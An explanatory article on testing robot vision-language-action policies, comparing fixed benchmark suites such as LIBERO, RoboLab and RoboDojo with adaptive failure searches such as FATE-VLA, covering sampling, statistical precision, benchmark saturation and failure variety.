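# Adaptive failure search and fixed benchmark suites in the testing of robot policies

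## What are the two ways of testing a robot policy?

A robot policy is a program, learned from data, that turns a robot's observations into movements. Developers can test it in two ways. The first is a fixed suite, a list of tasks and scenes chosen in advance. Developers run each policy they want to compare on the whole list and count its successes. Most robot benchmarks work this way. The second is an adaptive search, in which developers use the results so far to choose the next scene, usually to narrow down the conditions under which the policy fails.

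How often a policy fails in use, where it fails and how badly it can fail are different things. A test can measure one of them well and the others poorly, so the choice between a fixed benchmark suite and an adaptive failure search depends on what the tester wants to know.

### One attempt at one task

A robot policy might, for example, move an arm at a table to follow the instruction "pick up the mug". Many recent policies for such work are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build on a pretrained vision and language model and train to output robot actions. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how a VLA runs in a cycle. The model takes in the instruction and a camera image and predicts a small gripper action, consisting of a shift in three dimensions, a rotation, and a command to open or close. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new image,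 and the model predicts the next action from the instruction, the images and its own earlier actions. The cycle repeats until the robot completes the task or reaches a set number of steps.

A rollout is one attempt by the policy at a task, from one starting point. The test condition is everything the tester arranges for the rollout: the objects and their positions, the lighting, the camera, and the wording of the instruction.

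A success checker, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether the robot succeeded. Wang and colleagues list three checks for picking up an object: whether the robot grasped the right object, lifted it, and held it up for a short time. A simulator can compute all three, but on a real robot a person has to label the outcome, and people do not always agree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate on the way back and tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success. Automatic checkers for real robots exist, but they also have faults. The trained classifier in *AutoEval* (2025) returns only pass or fail, while a person could also grade how far the robot got. In a small preliminary trial for *VISOR* (2026), four of six vision-language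 models labelled every video a success.

### How quickly the conditions multiply

Wang and colleagues describe a tabletop scene with ten parameters, including the type, position and orientation of the target object, the number of other objects, the light intensity and the camera's pose. Even a few parameters can make exhaustive testing impractical. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied three on a real robot: the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, three table heights and three camera viewpoints. That gives 11 × 11 × 3 × 3 = 1,089 combinations per task. Not all of them are physically valid, but the team still ran 2,331 rollouts over three tasks, an average of 777 per task, to get nearly complete results against which to check its method.

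Real rollouts are slow because a person usually has to reset the scene after each one. According to Understanding Robots, a site that covers robotics, the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half for 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, 1,089 rollouts take about ten days. Testing with seven different objects raises the count to 7,623 and the time to ten weeks. Adding ten wordings of each instruction raises it to 76,230 rollouts and about two years. These estimates leave out changes in lighting and allow only one rollout per condition, which is weak evidence because chance affects every grasp.

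Simulation makes it easier to run many tests. Wang and colleagues ran 78,604 simulated rollouts in a little over 580 hours of GPU time, or under half a minute each. But positions, angles and light levels vary continuously, so no number of rollouts can cover every possible condition. Every test therefore covers only a sample of conditions, and the two ways of testing differ in how the tester chooses that sample.

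### Lists, random draws and searches

LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, is a simple example of a fixed suite. It has four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 saved starting states per task. *MiniWAM* (2026) starts trial *i* of each task from saved state *i*, so no trial affects a later one, and runs 2,000 rollouts in all.

A fixed suite can contain randomness if the tester makes the random draw before testing. *NS-VLA* (2026) uses stated random seeds to draw 1,200 scenes from LIBERO-Plus, a collection of 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO scenes, and tests every policy on the same list. This makes the comparison paired, so no policy can score higher because it was given easier scenes. A suite can also add variety and remain fixed. *RoboRecover* (2026) points out that benchmarks that introduce new lighting, cameras or robot states still start each rollout from a condition that someone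 specified in advance.

An adaptive search replaces the list with a loop. In the version of Liao and colleagues it runs as follows.

1. The tester draws a few conditions at random, runs the policy on them and scores each rollout.
2. A computer fits a surrogate model to the scores. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score for any untried condition, along with how uncertain the prediction is.
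3. A formula called the acquisition rule rates every untried condition, and the tester runs the one with the highest rating.
4. The new score goes into the data, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The acquisition rule determines what the search is for. Liao and colleagues want good predictions across all conditions, so they use rules that favour tests likely to improve the surrogate model most. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) has a similar aim across many tasks and policies. A tester who wants failures would instead favour conditions where the surrogate model predicts them, and would end up with a failure archive, a saved set of scenes in which the policy went wrong. Adaptive testing often seeks failures, but it doesn't have to.

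Random generation falls between a fixed suite and an adaptive search. A program creates a new scene for every rollout instead of drawing from a set list, but it ignores earlier results. Wang and colleagues produced 18,604 scenes this way. Their program picks target objects at random and places them, can also add clutter and shift the light or the camera, and discards duplicates and impossible requests, such as putting an apple inside a Coke can. If a tester saves the scenes and reuses them for every policy, they become a fixed suite.

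Experiments on adaptive search usually use random generation as the baseline. Liao and colleagues compare their method against it, as does *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), a study of searching for failing scenes in simulation. It is fair to require this comparison, because the added complexity of adaptive search is justified only if it finds more failures than random generation.

In adaptive random testing, an older technique, the tester generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests (*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, 2019). Despite its name, the technique belongs with random generation rather than adaptive search, because it ignores the results of those earlier tests.

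### How often, where and how badly

Let *x* be a test condition, and let the deployment distribution *p*(*x*) be how often *x* would occur in the use the tester cares about. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the policy fails under *x*. An invented example with three positions for the mug shows how much the tester's possible targets differ.

| Position of the mug | Share of use, *p*(*x*) | Chance of failure, *F*(*x*) | *p*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) |
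|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, middle of the table | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Lying on its side | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| At the edge of the table | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The failure rate is the average of *F*(*x*) weighted by use, Σ *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*). It is the sum of the last column, 4.8 per cent. Someone deciding whether the robot is worth buying needs this number.

The map of failures is the function *F* itself, the whole third column. An engineer needs the map to decide what training data to collect next, and an average can hide it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements and found success rates of 72 and 80 per cent. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth.

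The third target is an extreme case, which can mean either the likeliest failure or the worst one. The likeliest failure is the one that users will meet most often, the condition with the largest *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*). In the table, this is the mug on its side. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) expresses this search as maximising *p*(*x*) over all *x* that end in failure, for a simulator in which *x* covers every source of chance and so fixes the outcome. The worst failure is the one that does most harm, perhaps the mug at the edge, which may fall and break. Finding it requires a measure of severity, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft in a collision test. A checker that returns only pass or fail cannot provide one.

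The likelihood of a failure matters because an unrestricted search can nearly always find one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No self-driving system could avoid that collision, so developers would learn little from finding it.

To estimate the failure rate, a tester would naturally draw conditions at random from the deployment distribution, either afresh or once for a fixed suite. A fixed suite that is not drawn this way can give the wrong rate. For example, a suite with equal numbers of rollouts for the three mug positions would give a failure rate of about 47 per cent, ten times the true rate, because it gives the rare positions the same weight as the common one. A search that had learned to put the mug at the edge would do so repeatedly, and the policy would fail in 90 per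 cent of its tests. That figure is a hit rate, the share of the search's chosen tests that end in failure, and it depends on the search as much as on the policy.

Adaptive search has the advantage when failures are rare. Corso and colleagues call random search the naive approach and describe it as inefficient or even intractable in such cases. If one rollout in a thousand fails, random sampling needs a thousand rollouts on average to find a failure, which would take over nine days at Pantograph's pace. An adaptive search can use near misses to find one sooner.

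Adaptive search is also better for mapping where a policy fails, but only if it spreads its tests. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods built to find individual failures tend to converge on one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Even a long list of failures may have little variety. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only by a slight rotation of a piece of luggage.

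Each design tends to suit a particular target, but a careful design can serve several at once. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses one surrogate-based search to find failures, identify the most likely ones and estimate the overall probability of failure. A tester who knows how likely the search was to select each condition can also correct for uneven sampling with importance weights, which divide a condition's probability in deployment by its probability under the search. Both methods need a deployment distribution, which the tester has to get from data or expert judgement.

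### Choosing the next condition and choosing when to stop

Some testing methods are adaptive in a different way. They use earlier results to decide whether to run another rollout, but not to choose what that rollout will be. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, STEP, for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often. STEP assumes that each starting condition is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution.

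Testers who plan 50 rollouts per policy and find a difference that just misses statistical significance are often tempted to add 20 more and repeat the test. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false verdict, testing twice raises the total risk above 5 per cent. Snyder and colleagues call this p-hacking, even when it is unintentional. With STEP, the tester sets the acceptable total risk and the maximum number of rollouts at the start. After each pair of rollouts, the method concludes that the new policy is better, concludes that it is not better, or continues the test. It keeps the total risk within the limit and needs up to 32 per cent fewer rollouts than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to finer scores than pass or fail and reports needing 25 to 35 per cent fewer rollouts in simulation than a test of fixed size.

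Stopping early does not change how the test conditions are sampled, so the result still applies to success under the original distribution. Choosing conditions adaptively changes the mix of scenes, so a plain average of the outcomes no longer estimates success under that distribution. Liao and colleagues report that their search typically needs 20 to 40 per cent fewer trials, but this figure is not comparable with the savings from early stopping, because they count the rollouts needed to predict one policy's performance across many conditions, while Snyder and colleagues count those needed to rank two policies.

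### Origins

Most of these techniques are older than VLAs. Random testing comes from software engineering, where testers also noticed that inputs that crash a program tend to lie close together, so finding one failure can help them find the next (*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, 2020). Control engineers developed falsification, the search for any input that makes a system break its specification, and had tools for it such as S-TaLiRo by 2011. Lee and colleagues searched instead for the most likely failure while testing prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In 2026, Kanwal and colleagues applied several of these techniques to language-following robots. They proposed treating VLA evaluation as an "active failure discovery problem", in which the tester learns from each rollout where the policy is weak and generates the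 next scene accordingly.

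## What does a fixed suite measure well, and what does it miss?

A fixed suite works best for comparing two policies. Every policy is tested on the same scenes, so a difference in score comes from the policies and from chance. Testers can also run the suite on a new policy years later. But the suite includes only the conditions its designers thought of, and once it is public, developers can train policies to do well on it.

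### The same scenes for every policy

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) adapted two VLAs to a humanoid robot and compared them over several rounds of training. They point out that nobody can reset a real scene to an identical state, and that small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can change how hard a task is. To keep conditions similar, they fixed the starting layouts: six for packing an object into a box, ten for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and five for passing a plate from one hand to the other. Every model in every round made 100 attempts at each task, spread over that task's layouts.

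A fixed suite gives a clear record of progress. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device started at 53 per cent on the plate handover and reached 96 per cent after two rounds. π0.5, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence, went from 5 to 30 per cent.

Chen and colleagues, however, reused each round's test rollouts as training data for the next, so by the end the policy had trained on the same five layouts that produced its 96 per cent score. The score is good evidence of how well the policy handles those layouts, but only weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

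Shared scenes also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 of 100 scenes and policy B in 84. If each policy had its own random scenes, two equally good policies would show a gap this large more than one time in five. Now suppose both ran the same 100 scenes, and B failed in the ten scenes where A failed and in six others. Only those six scenes distinguish the policies, and A succeeded in all of them. If the policies were equally good, one policy would succeed in all six such scenes only one time in 32.

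In simulation, a fixed suite can be rerun enough times to isolate the effect of a single change in training. *PERMVLA* (Chen, Rui and colleagues, 2026) trained small policies on LIBERO that differed only in how they learned to predict a short sequence of movements. The baseline learned to predict the steps in chronological order, while the new version also practised filling them in out of order. Average success rose from 62.6 to 71.7 per cent, with 2,000 rollouts for each version. A control that used the extra computation for a second chronological pass scored 62.2 per cent, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

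A widely used suite also builds up a public record of scores. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, could compare their new policy with 14 earlier ones in a single table of LIBERO scores. However, the Allen Institute for AI warns on its leaderboard, *Unified evaluation results for Vision-Language-Action models across robot simulation benchmarks*, that test protocols are not fully standard and that scores may not always be comparable. The record is also incomplete. According to Understanding Robots, almost all the American models on leaderboards such as RoboDojo come from organisations like the Allen Institute and Nvidia, which have reasons to release open models. For most other American companies, the public has demo videos and blog posts.

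### How precise is a score?

A success rate from a limited number of rollouts is an estimate, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard way to show how uncertain it is. Suppose a policy succeeds in *k* of *n* rollouts. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the true success rate *p* at which *k* or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.025, summing over *i* from *k* to *n*.

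The upper end is the success rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer successes is 2.5 per cent, so the sum there runs from 0 to *k*.

In a post introducing its RoboLab benchmark, NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of its rollouts. With 70 rollouts, the uncertainty interval around that success rate runs from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. With 1,030, it runs from 88.0 to 91.8 per cent. Almost fifteen times as many rollouts make the interval about four times narrower, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts. NVIDIA adds that most published benchmarks use too few rollouts to tell two policies apart reliably. The company is promoting its own benchmark, but the arithmetic applies to any suite.

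Even a large suite is poor at separating policies that score near the maximum. Wei and colleagues report 97.2 per cent on LIBERO for Libra-VLA and 96.9 per cent for π0.5. In a run of 2,000 rollouts, that gap is six successes. The interval around 97.2 per cent would run from about 96.4 to 97.9 per cent, which includes π0.5's score. Researchers call a suite saturated when the best policies score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. A saturated suite can still be useful for distinguishing weaker policies, as the PERMVLA comparison shows.

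The interval covers only chance variation between rollouts, not variation between training runs, which can be larger. In the PERMVLA experiments, the baseline and the control with a second chronological pass had nearly equal averages, but on LIBERO's object suite they scored 88.0 and 65.4 per cent respectively. With 500 rollouts each, chance variation between rollouts cannot explain a gap of more than 22 points. The comparison used one random seed for training, so part of any difference between two methods may come from the particular training run.

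The interval also does not apply to new conditions. For the plate handover in *CLIFT*, 96 successes in 100 attempts give an interval of about 90 to 99 per cent for the success rate. Those attempts repeat five layouts about twenty times each, so a thousand more from the same layouts would narrow the interval without showing how the policy performs with the plate in other positions.

### What happened to LIBERO's high scores

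LIBERO dates from 2023 and was designed to study how robots learn a series of tasks over time. It became the standard test for VLAs, and by 2025 many of them scored above 90 per cent. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores were inflated because the test tasks are the training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A policy could therefore do well by repeating movements from its training data.

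Simple checks supported the suspicion. In a task where the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, the team swapped the bottle for a can of alphabet soup, and the policy grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the policy still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movement as before.

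Zhou and colleagues then tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) while systematically changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. Success rates fell to almost zero when they moved the objects or modified the task. The largest exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one of the four suites after the objects moved, while the other two models scored zero there.

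The effect of rewording is less clear, because the paper's introduction describes severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrasing, while its results describe the policies as apparently stable under new wordings and attribute this to overfitting. The second account fits better with the random-letters result, since new wording doesn't affect a policy that ignores its instruction. Such a policy still fails when the task changes but the scene looks the same.

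Zhou and colleagues call this memorisation, and they may be right, but a policy could also have learned a real skill that works only within a narrow range of positions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor with some of the same authors, describes the same failures and acknowledges that they do not by themselves establish memorisation. Either way, a LIBERO score above 90 per cent measures performance under conditions very close to those in the training data.

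LIBERO-Plus added changes of increasing difficulty to the test. Chen and colleagues ran their PERMVLA policies once in each of its 10,030 scenes. This is a good use of rollouts for estimating the average success rate, since the margin of error is at most about one percentage point either way. But one rollout per scene is too few to show which individual scenes cause failures, so the tester can only draw conclusions about groups of similar scenes.

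LIBERO-Plus makes all its changes before the robot starts to move. LIBERO-Pro2.0 has 22 changes of this kind and 20 that happen during the rollout, such as moving the object, blocking the camera's view or disturbing the arm. A change during the rollout can depend on what the robot has done so far, but the rule for triggering it is the same for every policy, so the suite is still fixed. The team set aside eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks for testing and released altered versions of the other 32 for training. They also checked the altered tasks in six rounds of review, with more than 82 hours of video, to remove those that no robot could complete.

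Seventeen policies scored between 63.8 and 98.5 per cent on the eight original tasks. Changes made before the rollout lowered the scores to between 33.9 and 71.2 per cent, and changes made during it lowered them to between 35.3 and 81.8 per cent. The ranking also changed. FastWAM, a policy that draws on a model of how scenes change, scored 97.8 per cent on the original tasks, compared with 93.3 per cent for π0.5, but when the changes came mid-rollout it scored 70.1 per cent and π0.5 scored 73.8 per cent.

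The averages hide much larger differences. On one change to how the robot carries out its commands, fifteen of the seventeen policies succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time, while X-VLA reached 71.7 per cent and LingBot-VA 86.7 per cent. The timing of a change also affects success. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 per cent of rollouts when the object's destination moved before the start, but in 29.2 per cent when it moved during the rollout. With camera changes, LingBot-VA did better when the change came during the rollout, succeeding in 60.8 per cent of rollouts compared with 6.3 per cent when it came before the start.

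### General robustness or a new list to learn?

Each new version of LIBERO comes with training data or an invitation for developers to make their own. A later rise in scores could therefore mean that policies handle change better in general, or only that they have learned the changes in that version. Robot makers often train for particular tasks, with good reason, since most robots in use do one narrow job. But skill at a known test may not transfer far beyond it. Understanding Robots reports that at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres, but robots in that race ran into a barrier instead of stopping.

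*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests two versions of the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on the original LIBERO suites and the other on LIBERO-Plus data as well. The two performed almost equally on a set of changes different from those in LIBERO-Plus. They scored 59.3 and 59.2 per cent respectively with changes made before the rollout, and 64.3 and 63.8 per cent with changes made during it. This is one pair of policies on eight tasks, but it is the most direct evidence here, and it suggests that training on one list of changes does little for performance on another.

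A second experiment looks more hopeful. LIBERO-Pro2.0 gave π0.5 extra training on eight tasks with five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations per task, then tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Success before extra training (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the object | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Position of the place where it goes | 71.0 | 73.2 |
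| Obstacle in the robot's path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| State of the robot | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Average | 47.9 | 70.1 |

More than two-thirds of the average gain comes from obstacles alone. Success rose by an average of about nine points across the other four kinds of change, and the policy still failed in almost four out of five rollouts with a shifted camera. So a policy can learn to handle a kind of change and apply this to new tasks, but the experiment does not test whether practice with obstacles helps with poor lighting, for example. A rising score would show general robustness only if the test included kinds of change that were absent from training.

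Testing changes one at a time can also miss failures that occur when they are combined. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5 per cent of rollouts under one change and 99.2 per cent under another. If the effects were independent, it would have succeeded in about 87 per cent of rollouts with both changes, but it succeeded in only 12.9 per cent. Four other policies succeeded in between 9.2 and 12.5 per cent with the same pair.

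The team takes this as a sign that robustness to single changes does not guarantee robustness to several at once. But the scores are suspiciously alike. With eight test tasks, 12.5 per cent is exactly one task, so the combination may have made the other seven nearly impossible for any policy. Even if this pair is misleading, combinations are hard for a fixed suite to cover. Forty-two kinds of change can form 861 pairs and 11,480 triples, and each change can also vary in strength. The designers have to guess in advance which combinations matter.

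### Suites with room left

LIBERO is saturated, but other fixed suites need not be. According to NVIDIA, LIBERO scores are high partly because developers usually train and test their policies on images from the same simulator. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tests policies only in settings absent from their training. The first RoboLab benchmark has 120 tabletop tasks, ranging from putting a small red cup in a bin to turning mugs upright and stacking the red ones on a shelf.

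The policies π0 and π0-FAST, a variant that encodes its actions differently, score far lower on NVIDIA's RoboLab than on LIBERO. In the LIBERO table of Wei and colleagues, where the policies had trained on LIBERO's own tasks, π0 scores 94.1 per cent and π0-FAST 85.5 per cent. On RoboLab's first group of tasks, π0 scores 6.4 per cent and π0-FAST 23.3 per cent, so their order is reversed. Both are among the five lowest of 21 policies on RoboLab's leaderboard, and those five succeed at most 26.7 per cent of the time on any of three groups of tasks. The reversal suggests that success after training on a suite's own tasks is a poor guide to how a policy will do in a new setting. NVIDIA also reports a strong correlation between RoboLab's ranking and that of RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots.

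RoboLab also records more than success and failure. It gives partial credit for completed steps, measures how smooth and fast the movement was, and logs dropped objects, collisions and grasps of the wrong object. These measures help show how badly a policy fails.

NVIDIA plans to delay saturation by adding new tasks and retiring old ones as policies improve. A user can set up a new task in minutes by placing objects from a library and writing an instruction. But each change to the suite makes the public record of scores less useful, because scores from different editions are comparable only if someone reruns the older policies.

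Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboDojo* that new objects, layouts and wordings often leave the required movements much the same, so a benchmark can vary all three and still test few skills. Their suite has 42 simulated tasks in five categories: generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences of steps, and open-ended instructions. The generalisation tasks put up to 25 distracting objects on the table. In one memory task, an object passes out of sight on a conveyor belt and the robot later has to pick out a matching one. Another 18 tasks run on real robots, which developers can use remotely under standard lighting and reset procedures. The team tested 30 policies and set up a public leaderboard.

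### How the mix of tasks decides the ranking

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulation leaderboard, ahead of models built specifically for robots. Understanding Robots compared the results task by task and found Astra's performance very uneven. It did extremely well on tasks that need general knowledge but only simple movements, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise work such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were more precise but could not handle the tasks that depend on meaning. Neither kind of model came close to mastering the whole suite, and Astra ranked first because enough of the 42 tasks suited its strengths.

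Replacing a single task can change such a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose that model A succeeds in 90 per cent of rollouts on knowledge tasks and 10 per cent on precision tasks, while model B succeeds in 20 and 70 per cent. If 20 of the 42 tasks are knowledge tasks and the rest are precision tasks, A leads by 48.1 to 46.2 per cent. If 19 are knowledge tasks, B leads by 47.4 to 46.2 per cent. More rollouts would not settle which model ranks higher, because the uncertainty is about which tasks belong in the suite.

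RoboDojo has since separated agent-based systems like Astra from VLAs and world models on its simulation leaderboard. Each list is now easier to read, but the order within it still depends on the mix of tasks. The designers chose that mix rather than drawing it from deployment, and few buyers will need a robot to spend equal time on each of the 42 tasks.

A buyer can correct for this if the suite reports results for each task. A laboratory that wants tubes placed in racks can give the precision tasks more weight and ignore the number tiles, without running new rollouts. The correction works only for conditions that the suite contains. If no scene has a mug at the edge of the table, no weighting can make the average reflect failures in that situation.

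## How does a search find scenes in which a policy fails?

The scenes a failure search collects depend on the score it uses to choose the next scene. A score that counts every failure equally leads to a different set of scenes from one that favours new kinds of failure or one that favours the hardest possible conditions.

### Choosing one scene

FATE-VLA, the method of Kanwal and colleagues, describes a scene by the type, position and orientation of the object the robot has to pick up. At the start, it has no results to learn from, so it spreads the tests out with adaptive random testing, which runs whichever random candidate is farthest from the scenes already tested.

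The program fits a surrogate model to the results once they include at least one success and one failure, which takes three or four rollouts on average for a policy that fails in a third of scenes. It refits the surrogate after each further rollout. The surrogate is either a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort scenes into likely failures and likely successes, or a random forest, which combines 150 such trees to estimate the probability of failure.

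Kanwal and colleagues tried two ways of using the predictions. Their sorting rule ranks the candidates from farthest to nearest and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. If it expects none to fail, the program runs the farthest. Their weighted rule gives each candidate a score:

score = *a* · *p*(fail) + (1 − *a*) · distance

Here *p*(fail) is the forest's estimate, and the distance is rescaled so that the candidate nearest to an earlier test gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The weight is *a* = min(0.85, *i*/*N*), where *i* is the number of the current test and *N* is the total. In a run of 200 tests, the weight rises steadily until test 170 and then stays at 0.85. The search therefore explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures. The weighted rule also draws some candidates from near earlier failures.

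An invented example with three candidates shows the change.

| Candidate | *p*(fail) | Distance | Score at test 20 (*a* = 0.10) | Score at test 100 (*a* = 0.50) | Score at test 180 (*a* = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spoon, close to an earlier failure | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.45 | **0.77** |
| B: spoon, in a less tested area | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.67 |
| C: apple, far from every earlier test | 0.10 | 1.0 | **0.91** | 0.55 | 0.24 |

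At test 20, the program runs the apple scene, although the forest predicts only a one in ten chance of failure. At test 180, it runs a scene that nearly repeats a known failure. With the same predictions, the sorting rule would choose B at every stage, because the surrogate predicts success in C and B is the next farthest.

### What the surrogate model added

Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs in SimplerEnv, a robot simulator. They chose a single task, picking up an object, because VLAs had done best on it in earlier studies, so failures should be harder to find. Each scene contained one of seven objects: a drinks can, a plastic bottle, an aubergine, a carrot, an apple, a spoon or a sponge. They ran each method for 200 tests on each policy and repeated every run ten times. The table gives the median hit rates in per cent.

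| Policy | Random generation | Spreading tests out, no surrogate | Sorting rule with forest | Weighted rule with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

For GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, the best search found about 131 failures in 200 tests, compared with 71 for random generation. On every policy except OpenVLA, the searches had found more failures than random generation within the first 50 tests. OpenVLA failed in almost every scene, so searching had no advantage. The same GR00T policy was tested in both cases, so the drop in success rate that Kanwal and colleagues describe, from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent, came from the choice of scenes.

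Nearly all of the gain in hit rate came from the surrogate, a decision tree. Spreading the tests out raised the hit rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over random generation. Adding the tree to that method, with nothing else changed, raised it by a further 28.3 points for GR00T, 18.6 for EO-1 and 13.3 for π0.

Spreading gave a weak result because Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) designed adaptive random testing to reach the first failure sooner when failures are rare. *Adaptive Random Testing* gives the example of a program that checks whether *x* + *y* > 3 when it should check whether *x* + *y* > 4. The inputs that expose the mistake form a narrow strip across the square of possible inputs. If the program passes at (2.2, 2.2), a test at (2.1, 2.1) will probably pass too, and a more distant test has a better chance of landing in the strip.

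The method was tried on 12 small numerical programs in which between 3 and 18 of every 10,000 inputs caused a failure. Choosing the farthest of ten random candidates cut the average number of tests before the first failure by 34 to 52 per cent in nine programs, and by 1 to 11 per cent in the other three. The benefit depends on failures forming strips or blocks instead of isolated points. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, earlier studies had found these patterns to be more common.

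GR00T fails in more than a third of random scenes, so random generation needs only about three tests to find a first failure. After that, evenly spread tests land in failing regions roughly in proportion to the size of those regions, as random tests do, so spreading the tests evenly barely changes the share of tests that fail.

Software testers had already raised doubts about the method. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted changes. They found that, for a small test set of fixed size, the method was only slightly more likely than random testing to reveal a failure. Calculating the distances also took so long that it would probably rule out practical use in most situations. The time spent on distances matters much less in robotics, where even a simulated rollout can take half a minute and a computer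 can compare ten candidates with 200 earlier scenes almost instantly.

The FATE-VLA experiment is good evidence that a surrogate helps a search find more failures than random generation does. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim by Kanwal and colleagues that testing should move away from static benchmarks, because they did not compare their method with a fixed suite. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare failures, because the simulated policies failed often enough to give the surrogate plenty of examples from the start. A policy that fails once in a thousand scenes might give the surrogate no examples of failure in 200 tests.

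### More failures, but mostly in the same places

To check whether the extra failures were all alike, Kanwal and colleagues used three measures of variety:

- *Trajectory coverage* divides the tabletop into small regions and gives the share of reachable regions that the tests covered.
- *Trajectory coverage under failure* counts only the regions covered by rollouts that failed.
- *Failed object coverage* is the share of the seven objects with which the policy failed at least once.

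The gains here were much smaller than the gains in hit rate. The table shows by how many percentage points the best search exceeded random generation on each measure.

| Policy | Hit rate | Trajectory coverage | Trajectory coverage under failure | Failed object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 29.7 | about 0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| EO-1 | 23.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| π0 | 19.7 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
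| OpenVLA | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 0 |

For GR00T, the number of failures rose by more than 80 per cent, but the share of regions with a failure rose only from 78.2 to 83.0 per cent. Most of the extra failures must therefore have been in regions that already had one. The share also had limited room to rise, because random generation had already found failures across most of the table.

The table overstates the searches' performance because it takes the best variant separately for each measure. The sorting rule with a random forest had the highest hit rate on GR00T, but its failed object coverage was 84.8 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for random generation. The weighted rule's hit rate was 2.5 points lower, but its coverage was 97.1 per cent. Adding only a decision tree to the spreading method gave a worse trade-off on EO-1 and π0, where the hit rate was well above that of random generation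 but the failures covered less of the tabletop.

In these experiments, the distance term mainly helped to stop the surrogate from sending the search back to the same objects. It contributed little to the number of failures found.

### Building variety into the goal

Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the search objective. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, explains the idea with a robot that helps a person cook. The person normally empties a pot of boiling water before the robot returns it to the stove. One day the person forgets, and the stove is far from the sink. The full pot is too heavy for the robot's outstretched arm, so the robot drops it.

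To find such cases, the tester first decides how scenes should differ. In this example, the two features are how rationally the person behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. The program divides the ranges of these features into a grid of cells and tries to fill each cell with the scene of that type in which the robot performs worst. The filled grid is called the archive. The search compares scenes only within the same cell, so it can keep a scene with a forgetful person and a distant stove as well as one in which the stove is close.

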